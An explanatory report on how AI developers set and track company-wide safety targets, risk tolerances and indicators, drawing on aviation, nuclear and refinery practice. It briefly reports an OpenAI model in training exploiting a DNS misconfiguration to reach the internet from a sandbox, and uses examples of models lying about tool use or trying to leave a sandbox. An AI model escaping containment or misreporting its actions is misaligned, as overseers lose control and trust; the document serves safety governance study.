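# Setting and tracking company-wide safety targets across teams at AI developers

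## What a company-wide safety target is and why AI developers set one

A company-wide safety target is a stated level of safety or piece of safety work that a company sets for all its teams together, either to achieve by a given date or to maintain continuously. Airlines, railways and nuclear operators have used such targets for decades. The companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted them more recently. They are mostly concerned with a few kinds of severe harm: someone steals a model, someone uses a model to make a weapon or break into computers, or a model acts outside the limits its developer set. Microsoft runs a company-wide security programme, and Anthropic publishes a list of dated safety goals.

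Much of the difficulty of safety work is organisational. Many people work on a model between the start of training and its release to paying customers, and they have different managers, deadlines and goals. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks, that some safety work needs collaboration "(and in some cases sacrifices)" from several parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. For example, a product manager with a launch in March is unlikely to lend engineers to a security project for six weeks because a colleague in another department asks. The colleague can point to a company-wide target if leadership has already set one that binds them both.

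### The terms, in one example

A hypothetical AI developer wants to make its best model harder to steal. It needs to protect the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can take their time removing its safeguards.

The leadership sets a *target* that from 1 July, nobody at the company can copy the weights without a second person's approval. The *indicator*, the quantity the company measures to check whether it is meeting the target, is the number of accounts that can still copy the weights without that approval. A program counts these accounts every night. The *threshold*, the value of the indicator at which a specified action becomes due, is one. If the program finds such an account after 1 July, the security team closes it the same day, even if this stops a training job.

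A *milestone goal* is a target that a team meets by finishing a defined piece of work by a set date. For example, the infrastructure team has until 31 March to build a storage system that requires two approvals. Even if the team finishes on time, the company could miss its target, because researchers may have left older copies of the weights on older disks. The *risk owner* is the named person accountable for keeping the risk within its limit, here the head of security. Each affected team writes a *local plan* that states what it will do, by when and with what resources. The team that trains the model, for instance, might plan for two engineers to spend six weeks rewriting the eleven programs that now open the weights directly, and note that they need test access to the new storage by 1 April.

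The numbers are made up, but the controls are realistic. In October 2024, Anthropic listed planned security measures that included requiring more than one person to approve access to model weights and replacing standing permissions with temporary ones.

### The teams and what each controls

Companies draw the boundaries differently and change them often, but the work usually falls to six kinds of team.

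| Team | What it controls | Where it depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, code and other data; the choice of data; the raw saved copies of the model | Infrastructure stores the copies, and security sets the rules for opening them |
| Post-training | The later training that turns the raw model into a usable one: what it refuses, how it behaves, how it uses tools | It inherits whatever the model learned in pretraining, and infrastructure must contain the model while it trains |
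| Product divisions | Which models customers get, with which tools and permissions, and when | They take the model's behaviour from post-training and the filters from misuse prevention |
| Security | Employees' access rights, devices, the watch for intruders, the response to a break-in | Other teams run the systems it protects and have to adopt its controls |
| Misuse prevention | The filters on requests and answers; the investigation and banning of abusive accounts | Product divisions decide where the filters run and what records exist to investigate |
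| Infrastructure | Data centres, cloud accounts, networks, and the servers on which models train and run | Research teams decide what runs there and how urgently |

The right-hand column shows why developers set a common target. Suppose the post-training team spends months teaching a model to refuse requests for weapon designs. If a raw copy from pretraining sits on a server with loose access controls, a thief can take that copy, which was never trained to refuse, and the post-training team's good work makes no difference. Anthropic describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link" on the page that lists its safety goals.

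A real case came close to this in April 2026. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. One member was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked earlier from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training work. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The weak point was at a supplier rather than an internal team, and the report concerns use of the model, not theft of its weights. But the people who built the model and decided who should have it relied on an access control elsewhere that failed, and the same thing can happen between two departments.

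On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet from an environment that was supposed to have none, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on an OpenAI post. The model exploited a gap in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built what it calls a Control Room, which can halt further output from a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is built into the shared servers that run the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

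The division of safety work between teams also changes over a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During training, the company relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. Of the teams in the table, infrastructure and security therefore do most of the work early on, while post-training, misuse prevention and the product divisions do more of it later. A target that applied to only one of these teams would cover only part of the model's life.

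### Safety frameworks

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks that states which protections a model needs at which capabilities. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) divides such a policy into four parts: how the developer's models might lead to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon; how it tests models for the relevant capabilities; which protections it considers adequate at each level of capability; and how it ensures that its staff follow the policy. The frameworks of that time usually also had "red lines", levels of risk at which a developer must stop training or releasing a model until it has found a way to make the model safe. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and the current version is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

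A framework specifies what protection a model needs, but gives much less detail on how the company will get a dozen managers to deliver it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The standards give top management ultimate responsibility, assign oversight to a separate body, and stress that the company must allocate enough resources across the whole firm. The frameworks do name someone responsible, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but Ziosi and colleagues found that most were ambiguous about resources or didn't mention them. (Anthropic's current policy does make its officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but doesn't define how much is sufficient.)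 An officer who answers for a whole policy is also not quite a risk owner in the sense above, a named person who answers for one particular risk. Company-wide targets and local plans supply these missing details about resources and ownership.

### Targets, commitments and thresholds

People often use "target," "commitment" and "threshold" interchangeably, and companies do not always discourage this. A target is a result the company works towards and owes an explanation for missing. A commitment is a promise, so a company that falls short has broken its word. A threshold fixes in advance what the company will do when a measurement reaches a certain point, without expressing a hope or making a promise about results.

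Anthropic's policy contains all three. It describes the goals in its roadmap as "not hard commitments", and the company says it will publicly grade its progress on them. It does commit to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its thresholds are based on capability, and the one for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Once a model meets that threshold, any risk report that covers it and leaves out important information must go to an outside reviewer.

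This kind of threshold is less exact than a nightly count of accounts, since someone has to judge whether a model has reached it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. It added that it was finding it harder to rule this out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

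OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out both a condition and a target. As a condition, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. The target is for that documentation to amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", meaning that it is not a standard its training runs already have to meet.

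Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Many people took this as binding, although a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors had nothing equivalent. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the language about pausing. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had let the commitment appear firmer than it was. They also relay Anthropic's argument that if crossing a threshold sets off very expensive work, or a halt, the company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed it.

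Williams and Freund came round to the new version after a rather negative first reaction. They think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that nobody will follow in practice, and they value the detail of the published goals. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Both points seem right. The change made the policy a more accurate description of what Anthropic will do, but also less demanding. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies. Its evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, and none of the companies graded got better than a C+.

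### The working cycle

The general pattern is to assign responsibilities, make a plan, carry it out, evaluate it and review it. It comes from standards such as ISO 31000, the international guideline on risk management. For a company-wide safety target, the pattern becomes seven steps, shown here with the stolen-weights example.

1. Set the target. The leadership decides on two-person approval from 1 July and names the head of security as risk owner.
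2. Choose the indicators. The company settles on the nightly count of accounts, and on the threshold, before it hands out any work. Otherwise each team will count in its own way and nobody can add up the results.
3. Divide the target. This step is the cascade, the translation of a company-wide target into targets for divisions and teams. Infrastructure gets the new storage system, pretraining and post-training get the old programs and stray copies, and the product divisions get the servers that answer customers.
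4. Obtain local plans. Each team writes down what it will do and what it needs. Somebody then has to read the plans together, because pretraining cannot start testing in April if infrastructure means to deliver in May.
5. Deliver. The teams do the work, alongside everything else they have promised.
6. Monitor. The risk owner follows the indicator and the state of each plan, and acts when a threshold is reached.
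7. Revise. The company changes the target, the indicator or the date in the light of what it has learned, and records why.

In practice, leadership also adjusts the company-wide plan in response to the teams' plans. If the work would take until September under those plans, leadership can find more engineers, drop other work or move the date, and it is far better off knowing this in February than in June.

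Revision is the step most open to abuse, because a company can always meet a target by loosening it. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month interval its policy allowed. It then lengthened the interval to six months. Its stated reason, that rushed testing produces worse tests, is sensible, but the change would have looked much the same to an outsider if the company had merely wanted more time. Under its current policy, Anthropic is to "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them.

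### What outsiders can see of this

There is little public evidence on how AI developers set targets internally, and most of it comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic publishes its goals with redactions and gives the full version to its employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Kumari noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of the safety testing behind any indicator also stays in-house.

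Outside reviewers have mostly had to work from published documents. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' written frameworks on 65 criteria and found all of them far from strong. Google DeepMind objected that the exercise left out some of its safety work, and a reviewer with only the documents cannot check that claim.

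Accounts from insiders are rarer. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson also wrote that in three and a half years he had, as far as he knew, never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, calling the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". Robinson's is one man's account of one company, but Achiam's agreement makes it hard to dismiss.

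More independent evidence may be coming. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will have access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, and that their reports are still to come. The firms will examine how models behave, how they are monitored and how good the company's tests are. As ITPro describes the work, none of the four will examine how OpenAI divides safety work among its teams.

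## How a tolerable level of risk becomes a numerical target

In the stolen-weights example, the company could easily pick a number because it wanted no accounts that could copy the weights without a second approval. Misuse of a released model is harder to quantify because some customers will try to use the model for an attack, no filter catches all of them, and the only way to eliminate the risk is not to release the model. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the company can tell its misuse-prevention team how good the filters have to be.

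In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues describe how to turn a tolerable level of risk into a numerical target that a team can work towards. Most of them work at SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' frameworks, and they took much of the method from older industries.

### From a tolerance to a pair of thresholds

The method starts with a *risk tolerance*, the highest level of risk that an organisation or society has said it will accept. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as a probability and a severity over a period, which they illustrate with a less than 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. Where nobody can price the harm, they would accept a probability attached to a described event, and they illustrate this with a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

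Next, the developer maps the ways the AI system could lead to the harm. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which follow a fault forward to its consequences, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. For a cyber attack, the steps might be finding a hole in a company's software, writing a program to exploit it and getting that program to run. Experts then estimate how much the model would help at each step. Campos and colleagues suggest asking them, for instance, which task a model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's odds of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points. Results from a test made of such tasks could be related to real-world risk more directly than an ordinary benchmark score.

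The developer can then set a pair of thresholds. One is for a *key risk indicator* (KRI), a measurable proxy for how dangerous the model could be, and the other is for a *key control indicator* (KCI), a measurable proxy for how well a protection works. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, the KRI is the model's score on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. If the model reaches 60%, the developer must hold its weights at "security level 3", on a scale of resistance to theft, to keep the risk within the $500 million tolerance. The KCI threshold is the safety target, which the developer must meet once the model reaches the KRI threshold. A developer that cannot meet the target must pause development until it can.

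They propose that developers do most of this work before the final training run. A company can often predict roughly how capable its next model will be from earlier ones, and strong protection against theft takes a long time to build. The people doing the calculations are also under less pressure when no release date is close.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A developer is about to release a model that can help with hacking. Let *N* be the number of attempts per year to use the model in a serious attack, *u* the share of them that would succeed because of the model if nothing stopped them, and *k* the share that the safeguards stop. Then:

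expected harmful events per year = *N* × *u* × (1 − *k*)

Suppose *N* is 2,000 and *u* is 0.1%. Without safeguards, the model would cause two successful attacks a year. Leadership has set a tolerance of 0.02 attacks a year, or one every fifty years on average. Safeguards can therefore let through only one in a hundred of those attacks, so *k* must be 99%.

If the next model is twice as useful to attackers, *u* rises to 0.2% and *k* must rise from 99% to 99.5%. To get there, the team has to halve the number of attacks its safeguards miss.

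To turn this into paired thresholds, the developer needs to link *u* to something it can measure before release, in this example the score on a hacking test.

| Score on the test (KRI) | Attempts that would succeed because of the model (*u*) | Events per year with no safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop (KCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.05% | 1 | 98% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 2 | 99% |
| 75% | 0.2% | 4 | 99.5% |
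| 90% | 1% | 20 | 99.9% |

For a given number of attempts, the company can choose any two of the tolerance, the danger of the model and the strength of the safeguards, then calculate the third. If its best safeguards stop only 98% of attempts, it can stay within the tolerance with a model that scores 40% on the test but not with one that scores 60%. Releasing the more capable model would mean accepting 0.04 events a year, twice the stated tolerance. Campos and colleagues think developers are usually in this position. Few protections exist against the most serious risks, so capability is the main thing a developer can still vary.

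The company doesn't control *N*. If hacking with AI becomes cheaper and the number of attempts doubles, *k* has to rise to 99.5% even though the model is the same. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to also track conditions outside the company, such as how much criminals use language models. Few developers do this; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores ten of twelve developers at 10% or less on this point.

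The formula also assumes that safeguards stop dangerous attempts as often as clumsy ones. This is optimistic, because a skilled attacker is more likely both to succeed and to evade a filter. A filter that stops 99% of all attempts may therefore stop a much smaller share of the dangerous ones.

### Where aviation and nuclear power got their numbers

US rules require any "catastrophic failure condition" in an airliner to be "extremely improbable". Such a condition is a fault or combination of faults that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, translates "extremely improbable" for manufacturers in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

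Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the chance of a severe accident to be about one in a million per flight hour. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of such accidents, and concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one per ten million flight hours. Because checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, which comes to one in a billion.

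Campos and colleagues cite one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 aircraft-years, as the acceptable frequency in aviation. This makes aviation sound stricter than it is, because the limit applies to each failure condition separately. A hundred failure conditions at the limit would add up to one catastrophe per ten million hours, before counting accidents with other causes. The FAA states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

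The FAA doesn't rely on the number alone either. It generally doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A manufacturer that meets the number still falls short if experience indicates that such a failure can happen. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, never to rely on a single safeguard to prevent a catastrophe, without having to estimate a probability.

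The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, says engineers had no method for calculating the overall risk of a commercial reactor until a 1975 study. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's advisory committee recommended numerical goals, and the next year it proposed a trial set based on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, so the committee proposed a limit of ten delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

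The NRC's 1986 policy also set risk by comparison. One of its goals, as the NRC later restated it, is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the cancer deaths that people living nearby face from all other causes. Engineers can't measure that directly, so the NRC also uses a subsidiary target for the reactor itself. Kadak (2008), in his course notes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives this target as damage to the reactor core less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

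The 1980 proposal had already used this figure as a goal for large-scale fuel melting. Given sabotage, earthquakes and failures that happen together, the committee doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that the true frequency was far lower. It therefore also proposed a limit on how often radioactive material could escape after a melt. An AI developer that cannot plausibly show that its filters stop more than 99% of attacks could likewise set a second target for what happens after an attack gets through, such as how quickly it finds and bans the attacker.

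These figures still have a modest status. In 1998 the committee wanted to make core damage a fundamental goal (NRC, 2000). The commissioners turned down a later proposal to state such a goal in words, and the NRC told its staff to record that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. The 1986 statement was never a regulation, though it shaped how the NRC decides whether a plant must pay for improvements.

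### What AI developers publish

Very few AI developers have published a number that a model must meet before release. The plainest example came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) had two limits:

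- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

xAI gave neither a tolerance nor a calculation to support these limits. In the invented example, safeguards that let through 1 attack in 20 would allow 0.1 events a year, five times the tolerance. A 1-in-20 limit also means less than it seems to if a user can keep asking. Someone who rewords a request twenty times, with an independent 5% chance each time, has a 64% chance of at least one answer.

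The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the framework's limits "near-meaningless". It discusses an earlier version, but the limits were the same. According to the post, xAI argued that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, raised no serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, although the honesty limit had no exception for coding models.

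xAI said in December 2025 that it planned to add more thresholds. Instead, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June, has no limit on either rate. The company now promises to apply acceptance criteria to each risk, with a safety margin, and to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It does still measure such things. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reports how often that model responded to harmful requests and concludes that in chat it refused almost all of them. Dropping the limits probably cost little in safety, since they were so loose, but an outsider can no longer compare a published result with a published limit and see that xAI has missed it.

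OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies are among the twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, mostly define dangerous capabilities in words. OpenAI puts a number on one threshold, for AI that improves AI. As the assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes it, a model would meet this threshold by producing a generation's worth of progress "in 1/5th the wall-clock time" it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also contains numbers. These figures define how capable a model must be before more protection is due, but not how much harm the company would accept. Google DeepMind has a single "critical" level for nearly every risk, with no lower level to show that a model is getting close. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, and the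 assessment criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that don't specify how much is meaningful.

Limits described in words can cover capabilities that nobody can test well yet, and they let experts weigh evidence that doesn't fit into a score. But a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" could describe a model that raises the number of successful attacks by a tenth or one that multiplies it by ten. A misuse-prevention team cannot work out from that phrase whether its filters need to stop 90% of attempts or 99.9%.

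### Are the probabilities too uncertain?

One objection is that nobody knows the inputs. If experts cannot say whether *u* in the invented example is 0.01% or 1%, the required *k* could be anywhere from 90% to 99.9%, and the calculation does little to set a target. A precise-looking result may even do harm if managers forget how it was calculated. xAI likewise calls the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, "difficult to directly predict".

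Aviation gives the objectors some support. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify flight crew errors, and it exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. People who misuse AI and deliberately try to defeat its safeguards are surely harder to predict than a pilot's mistakes. Aviation's numbers are also backed by decades of flights. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, along with its other rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. Campos and colleagues themselves concede that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI would cause harm, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that meeting a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

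SaferAI's researchers have built the models anyway, starting with cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine of them. Each breaks an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The first three correspond roughly to *N* and *u* in the formula above, and the last adds severity. The models take an AI system's benchmark scores as input, which is the link that the invented table assumed. Across the nine, AI made attacks faster and more effective and widened the choice of targets, though the mechanism differed between models.

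The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), argues for using numbers because people can prove them wrong. Almost any outcome fits a prediction that a model will "significantly" increase fraud. But if a company predicts forty extra cases and investigators find four hundred, someone can go back through the steps behind the prediction and look for the bad estimate.

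Risk estimates for cybercrime can be tested fairly soon because attacks are common. Estimates for an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its developer's control are much harder to test, because there is no series of past events to compare them with. Researchers have built nine working risk models, which shows that they can produce such estimates but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

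Uncertainty is still a weak reason to set no number, because the company has to decide whether to release the model with or without one. When a manufacturer cannot validate critical data, the FAA advises building extra caution into the analysis or the design. In the invented example, that means planning for the bad end of the range and requiring 99.9%. The nuclear advisory committee took a similar view in 1979, accepting that decisions would often rest mainly on engineering judgment and wanting numbers as yardsticks for that judgment. For now, AI developers could reasonably use numbers in the same way, with the range of uncertainty printed beside each figure.

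### Who should set the tolerance

Even with better estimates, someone must still decide how much harm to accept, and engineers have no special authority on that. The NRC history describes the choice of safety criteria as a "predominantly social and political task". Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI through a democratically legitimate process. The case for this is that a developer earns the revenue from a release, while most of the people an attack would hurt have no say in the release.

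The case for letting companies set their own risk tolerance rests mainly on timing. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, no regulator had set a tolerance for AI and no developer had stated one explicitly. They argue that developers were already setting one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, so outsiders could not tell what it was. As an interim measure, they propose that each developer publish its tolerance, consult the public on it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A company that did so would face criticism that its vaguer competitors avoid, which may be why a voluntary approach has produced few numerical tolerances.

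California's law on frontier AI, as xAI quotes it, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. "Foreseeable and material" is the law's only description of likelihood, so a developer still has to decide what probability of such an incident is too high.

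## How indicators are chosen and tested

Once a company has decided how much risk to accept, it needs to measure whether it is within that limit. It can rarely measure the risk directly. The hypothetical developer in the hacking example tolerates one successful attack every fifty years, and counting attacks would take decades to show whether it was meeting that target. The company therefore has to measure something else that it has good reason to think rises and falls with the risk.

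### Four kinds of indicator

| What the company measures | Example at an AI developer | What this cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurred | Confirmed cases per quarter in which a customer used the model to break into a computer system | Attacks that nobody traced to the model, and disasters that have not happened yet |
| Model behaviour | Share of test conversations in which the model lies about having used a tool | Behaviour in situations that the test leaves out, or once the model no longer thinks it is in a test |
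| Strength of protections | Share of test attacks that the filters stop | Whether the filters stop attacks the testers didn't think of, and whether they run on every product |
| Completion of work | Share of servers moved to storage that requires two approvals | Whether the finished work made theft any harder |

The key risk indicators in the previous section measure what a model can do, so they belong in the second row, and the key control indicators belong in the third.

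Completed work is the easiest indicator to count but the least direct measure of the harm, as the stray copies in the stolen-weights example show.

Counts of actual harm can mislead as a measure of safety. For the most severe harms, the count stays at zero until it is too late, and a company that fails to detect harm reports the same zero as a company that is safe. Better detection can also raise the count. A misuse-prevention team that hires five more investigators will probably report more misuse next quarter, even if customers' behavior doesn't change.

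### What BP measured at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while starting up a unit. Hot flammable liquid escaped into the air through a stack and ignited. The explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

BP then appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge whether its refineries were safe. These rates had improved a good deal, which BP took as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of a major accident.

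Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. The panel called preventing these accidents "personal safety". "Process safety", the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, depends on different things, such as equipment design, alarms and pipe inspections. Explosions are so rare that they hardly affect a refinery's injury rate in a normal year, so the rate can improve while the pipes corrode.

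BP had other figures that looked much worse. Texas City recorded 399 incidents in which material escaped from equipment in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. It also had 1,788 overdue inspections in 2004. BP had told a board committee in 2003 that it would monitor both measures, but Baker and colleagues concluded that the company apparently "did not understand or accept" what such data indicated about the risk of a major accident. The refining division's performance report for 2005, the year of the explosion, tracked four measures of injuries and driving and four of the environment.

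The panel's findings show how a company can manage by the wrong indicators even when it collects the right ones. They don't prove that better indicators would have prevented the explosion, because the panel did not investigate its cause. An AI developer would also be managing by the wrong indicator if it treated a falling rate of offensive answers as evidence that its model wouldn't help someone build a weapon. Offensive answers are tempting to report because they are common enough to count every week.

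### Leading and lagging indicators

A *lagging indicator* measures harm or failure that has already happened, such as the number of leaks. A *leading indicator* measures conditions that come before harm, such as overdue inspections. Baker and colleagues wanted companies to use both. Major accidents are too rare, and their causes too varied, for past accidents to help much in predicting the next one. Leading indicators give an earlier warning, but equipment can still fail when every inspection is up to date. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) cautions that neither kind predicts the future.

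In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, tells companies to list the controls that prevent a major accident, then give each important control a lagging indicator and one or more leading ones. If the control is equipment inspection, the leading indicator might be the share of safety-critical equipment that engineers inspect on schedule. The lagging indicator would be the number of times such equipment breaks down through wear. A breakdown counts even if nobody gets hurt, so the company gets far more data than it would by counting only accidents.

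Each leading indicator also needs a "tolerance", HSE's term for the threshold at which senior managers are told about a problem. The management team should set it, rather than the person who does the work. Otherwise, the head of maintenance could decide how much overdue maintenance to report.

Pairing a measure of safety work with a measure of harm is most useful when the two give conflicting results. Suppose a misuse-prevention team reviews 98% of suspicious accounts within a day, but some of those accounts are later used to attack people. The reviews are prompt but ineffective, so the team needs to change how it does them. If the reviews are often late and no attacks follow, HSE's guidance suggests that the company is probably measuring something too far removed from what prevents attacks. That conclusion is risky for rare harms, because the company may have been lucky. HSE notes that chance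 often decides whether a failure has minor or catastrophic results.

In 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended that the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, develop a common set of indicators. API released the standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in April 2010, according to CCPS, an industry centre for chemical process safety. Now in its third edition, the standard sorts indicators into four tiers. Companies can publish national figures for the first two tiers, while each plant uses the other two internally. The right-hand column below is a hypothetical version for an AI developer.

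| Tier | Refinery | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escape of material with greater consequences | Someone steals a model's weights |
| 2 | Escape of material with lesser consequences | A model in training gets limited access to the internet |
| 3 | Challenge to a safety system | A model tries to leave its sandbox and the last barrier stops it |
| 4 | Weakness in operating discipline or management | Reviews of employees' access rights are overdue |

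Lower tiers usually contain more events, so a company can see a trend in them before anything serious happens. Keim explained in testimony for API that comparing companies requires an indicator defined precisely enough for everyone to apply it consistently. "Limited access to the internet" would need a much more precise definition before two AI developers counted it the same way.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) closed its recommendation in 2022, fifteen years after issuing it. It accepted the standard but regretted that the drafting committee had included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders. It also noted that the American Petroleum Institute had sought a broad membership and that joining was voluntary. An AI standard written only by developers would have the same weakness, because they would be choosing the figures the public uses to judge them.

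### What to count, and what to divide by

American companies report injuries per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 employees work in a year. Dividing by hours lets companies compare a small refinery with a large one. AI developers have several possible denominators, including messages, conversations, customers and hours of work by an AI agent, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a user sends twenty messages in one conversation asking for help with an attack, and the filter stops nineteen of them. The filter's success rate is 95% if the developer counts messages but 0% if it counts conversations, because one request got through.

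A rate can also improve while the harm stays the same. If a company's traffic doubles and the number of attacks doesn't change, attacks per million conversations fall by half. Rates are fine for comparing two models, but a company that sets its tolerance as a number of harmful events per year has to count the events.

BP's refineries used different units to count overdue pipe inspections. A system of pipes can have hundreds or thousands of points at which inspectors measure the thickness of the wall. Toledo counted overdue points and reported 1,803 at the end of 2005. Carson counted overdue systems and reported about 360. Carson's lower figure doesn't mean it had fewer overdue points, because each of those systems contained many. Whiting tracked both, and in 2005 it had 250 overdue systems and 51,870 overdue points. Baker and colleagues didn't prefer either method, but they thought the inconsistency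 made the indicator less useful.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a team sends 100 harmful requests to a model and the model refuses them all. The team cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

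(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test produces no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. After 100 trials with no failures, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. To support a claim that it is below 0.5%, the team needs about 600 trials with no failures.

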